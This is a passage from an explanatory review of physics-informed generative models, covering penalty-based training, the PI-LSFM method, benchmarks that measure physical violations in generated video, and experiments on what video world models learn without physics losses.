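Another way to avoid the averaging problem is to run the whole sampling procedure during training and penalise only finished samples. Zhou and colleagues point out that this often takes hundreds of steps. A one-step generator needs much less computation because it turns noise into a finished sample in a single calculation.

A strong penalty can still make a generator's outputs too uniform, a failure called mode collapse. A generator that always returns (1, 0) obeys the circle law perfectly, just as the frozen pendulum conserves energy. Only the data part of the loss rewards variety, and a large penalty weight can overwhelm it.

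Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) demonstrated it in *Physics-Informed One-Step Generation on Long-Short Flow Maps*, using three clusters of points close to the unit circle. They trained a consistency model, a common kind of one-step generator, with various penalty weights. The table gives the mean squared residual, multiplied by 10,000, for three batch sizes (the number of examples in each training step). The last row gives results for their own method, PI-LSFM.

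| Model and penalty weight | 3 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency model, 0 | 3,997 | 574 | 366 |
| Consistency model, 1 | 221 | 198 | 158 |
| Consistency model, 10 | 190 | 147 | 68 |
| Consistency model, 30 | 774 | 143 | 39 |
| Consistency model, 100 | 240 | 98 | 33 |
| PI-LSFM | 8.0 | 3.0 | 0.7 |

Many samples missed the circle when the weights were small, while large weights often caused the samples to lose some of the three clusters. The evidence for this loss of variety is in plots of the samples at a batch size of 3, since the residuals in the table do not measure variety.

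Measuring variety requires comparing whole sets of samples. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that points must move to turn one set into the other. If the three clusters were equally spaced and every sample fell in the same one, the violation rate could be zero, but two-thirds of the samples would have to move by √3, giving a Wasserstein distance of 1.15.

PI-LSFM calculates a nearby target for each generated sample x and trains the network to move towards it:

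target = x + ½(R − G) + λF

R is a weighted average of real examples and G is a weighted average of generated samples, with the most weight on those closest to x. The R part pulls x towards real data, while the G part pushes it away from other generated samples, which counteracts crowding. F is the direction that reduces the squared residual fastest. Because x is a finished sample, the penalty does not act on an average of possible outcomes.

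On Darcy flow, which describes fluid seeping through a porous material, using only the pull or only the push in the data term gave a Wasserstein distance at least 20 times as large as using both. The next table compares the full method with others on this problem. Flow matching is related to diffusion and learns to turn noise into data, and PBFM adds a physical penalty to it. PIDM is a diffusion model with a physical penalty.

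| Method | Steps per sample | Mean squared residual | Distance from data (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching, no penalty | 20 | 4.159 | 0.059 |
| PBFM | 20 | 0.838 | 0.138 |
| PIDM | 100 | 0.022 | 3.103 |
| Consistency model with penalty | 1 | 0.107 | 6.453 |
| PI-LSFM | 1 | 0.055 | 0.108 |

Samples from ordinary flow matching matched the data best but violated the physical law most. PIDM had the smallest residual, but its samples were much further from the data. PI-LSFM did well on both measures, although its main results come from a single training run. On this problem it also relied on a separate network to compare samples by their features, and training was more likely to collapse without it.

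Li and colleagues then generated turbulent flows at 16 Reynolds numbers that were absent from training but not necessarily outside the training range. The law here, conservation of mass in an incompressible fluid, is linear. PI-LSFM's residual was 0.040, compared with 0.136 for PBFM and 0.231 for flow matching without a penalty, but the squared error of its average flow was about six times as large as theirs. On air flow around a pitching wing, PI-LSFM's residual was more than 2,000 times smaller than PBFM's, but the squared error of its average fields was 3.5 times as large.

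The clearest test of distribution shift used structures that must carry a load with a limited amount of material. Each model generated a design and its displacement under load, first for boundary conditions like those in the training data and then for different ones. The residual measures how far the forces are from balancing. The compliance error measures how much more a typical design deforms under its load than a reference design does.

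| Model | Residual (× 1,000), familiar | Residual (× 1,000), unfamiliar | Compliance error, familiar | Compliance error, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, no penalty | 1.86 | 1.97 | −0.20% | 0.30% |
| PIDM | 1.24 | 1.29 | 0.06% | 0.56% |
| PI-LSFM | 1.66 | 1.95 | 0.00% | 1.86% |

PIDM's residual was about a third lower than the unpenalised model's in both settings, so the penalty still improved compliance with the physical law under the shift. However, PIDM's designs were no stiffer than the unpenalised model's. PI-LSFM's advantage in the residual shrank from 11% to 1% under the shift, and its designs deformed more under load than those of the other two models.

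### Measuring impossible events in video

A video generator produces images from a text description, an opening image or both. Researchers often call it a world model when it predicts how an environment will change, especially in response to actions. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, surveyed 200 papers on world models and concluded that the field still lacks formal guarantees that these models obey physical laws. Simulating physics was a main contribution of 17% of the papers, a figure that measures researchers' attention rather than how well the models work.

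Checking whether a video obeys a physical law is difficult because masses and velocities are not recorded in its pixels. One approach, used in *VideoPhy-2* (2025), is to have people mark violations of named laws, such as a golf ball that moves before the club strikes it. *WorldModelBench* (2025) scores each video 0 or 1 on each of five rules, including that solid objects do not pass through one another. Such scores reveal obvious violations, but a ball that falls 10% too slowly may look fine.

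Tracking software can measure motion more precisely. *PVBench* (2026) calculates the relative error in total momentum,

e = |p − p̂| / |p|

where p and p̂ are the momenta being compared. The text description states the ratio of the masses, which is enough because their overall scale cancels. If the heavier of two balls has twice the mass of the other and moves at 3 units towards it while the other is at rest, the momentum is 6. If they then move at 1 and 3 units, it is 5, and the error is 17%. For energy, the total should stay constant without friction and never rise with it. *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models* (2026) applies similar checks to vehicle collisions by estimating real distances from a single camera's view.

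Objects in generated videos can also vanish, duplicate or stand still, which makes tracking meaningless. *Evaluating Newtonian Mechanics in Video Generative Models with Real Physical Systems* (2025) discards these videos and records how often each failure occurs. These rates are essential because an average over the remaining videos omits some of the worst violations. The motion of one generated double pendulum fitted the equations with an error of only 0.05, but the same procedure gave an error 50 times smaller for the real pendulum.

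Automatic judges are another option, but they can learn the wrong cues. In *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?*, Esfahani, Salem and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to name physical errors in still images, such as missing shadows and floating objects. One model's macro-F1 was 64.0% on new scenes, but 40.8% when an unfamiliar method had created the same kinds of error in scenes that looked like those in training. A video generator trained to score well with such a judge might learn to avoid the cues instead of the errors.

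### Penalties on generated motion

Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, trained a video generator with a penalty based on optical flow, which estimates how far each part of an image moves between frames. Under constant acceleration, the flow φ changes by the same amount from one frame to the next, so

φ(next) − 2φ(now) + φ(previous) = 0

Flows of 2, 4 and 6 pixels satisfy this rule, but so do flows of 0, 0 and 0. To keep the object present, a second term compares the appearance of the generated video with that of a simulated one. The penalties are applied to generated videos rather than to averages at noisy stages.

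The generator had already trained on 50,000 simulated videos of objects falling, flying or sliding on ramps.

| Further training | Velocity error | Acceleration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.279 | 3.32 |
| Appearance term only | 0.279 | 3.33 |
| Acceleration penalty only | 0.274 | 2.53 |
| Both | 0.263 | 3.04 |

The acceleration penalty alone gave the lowest acceleration error, but it also made objects disappear.

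Le and colleagues also tested higher drops, faster throws, steeper ramps and altered friction. On these motions, using both penalty terms reduced the velocity error by 10% and the acceleration error by 16%, compared with 6% and 8% on familiar motions. This is direct evidence that a penalty can help under distribution shift, although the test did not separate the effects of the two terms. The improvement was modest compared with the effect of the shift, since the penalised model's acceleration error was still 5.16, while the unpenalised model's was 3.32 on familiar motions.

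The new motions followed the same law, in simulated scenes with a fixed camera. An impact does not follow that law, so the penalty is misspecified at the moment of landing if the clip includes it. Each clip lasts two seconds, and an object dropped from 1.5 metres lands after about 0.55 seconds.

Other soft constraints are further from exact laws. *PhysFlow* (2026) penalises abrupt changes in optical flow and the energy stored in stretched or squeezed material. The first penalty favours smooth motion, but a bouncing ball changes direction abruptly. *Physics-Informed Video Generation via Mixture-of-Experts Latent Alignment* (2026) applies residuals for waves, strain and the transport of mass to a video model's internal codes. A small residual in these codes does not prove that mass is conserved in the visible scene, because a "density" in the codes has no fixed physical scale.

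For world models of robots, *PH-Dreamer* (2026) criticises penalties that treat the robot as a closed system and instead tracks the energy that the robot's actions supply. *Multi-Horizon Future Discovery for Physics-Informed Exploration* (2026) adds a Hamiltonian penalty with a weight of 1 to a world model whose other loss terms include one for reconstructing the agent's next observation.

*IMPACT* (2026) applies physical terms during sampling and leaves the trained model unchanged. A simulation calculates how an object should move. At each sampling step, the program adjusts the model's estimate of the clean video to match that motion and keep the background still. Choosing one motion in advance reduces the averaging problem, but the physics then comes from the simulation.

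*Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) applies its correction only during the first five sampling steps and concentrates training on the noisiest 10%, where, according to the paper, motion is determined. The estimate also averages over the most outcomes at these stages. Restricting a nonlinear penalty to the last, clearer stages would avoid most of Jensen's gap, but it might be too late to change the motion. The paper's systematic test uses ratings of how well videos match their descriptions and common sense, so it measures plausibility rather than the size of physical errors.

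### What video models learn without a penalty

*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a baseline for judging these methods. The study adapted six pretrained video models to predict how a hanging object swings when an earthquake shakes the ceiling. The models were trained on 5,206 videos of lamps, with no physical law in the loss, and tested on 400 unseen cases that introduced new earthquakes, buildings, pendulum lengths or objects.

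One test concerned a subtle effect. A pendulum's period grows with the angle θ of its swing, approximately as

T = T₀(1 + θ²/16)

so a 60° swing takes about 7% longer than a 10° swing. The nonlinear terms behind this effect accounted for only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement in training. Even so, five of the six models reproduced the effect after seeing two seconds of true motion.

From a single image, only the model Wan did so, and only in three of four random seeds. Another model, Hunyuan, left an object released at 60° hanging motionless. It had produced a correct swing after two seconds of true motion, so it probably failed to work out the starting state from the image, and a penalty on the equation of motion might not fix that.

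The models also extrapolated beyond the training lengths of 0.81 to 1.51 metres. In tests at 0.70 and 1.76 metres, the lengths implied by Wan's swings had a median error of at most 6.3%. Two models trained from scratch on the same videos fitted validation cases about twice as closely as Wan, but when shown three hanging objects, both merged them into one. All six pretrained models kept the objects separate. This fits the argument in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* that the diversity of training data limits how far a world model can generalise.

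The model still predicted brief events poorly. When a rocking block hit the floor, the predicted loss of speed was 31% of the true loss. Replacing the model's own earlier frames with true ones reduced the position error by about a fifth, but the predicted loss of speed was still less than half the true value. Most of these tests used a fixed side view and a black background. Li, Wang and colleagues did not train a version with a penalty, so their results do not show whether a penalty would have corrected the impacts.

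A change in the physical law is a harder test because ordinary footage contains no examples of it. *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models* trained models on three bodies that attract one another and tested them on bodies that repel. The successful model multiplies a learned interaction by the known strength G, so changing the sign of G reverses every force. It predicted the repulsive motion at all three strengths tested, with errors of 0.03 to 0.18 relative to the variance of the true motion. A model with the same energy-conserving structure but without this multiplication had an error of about 2.7 and still predicted attraction.
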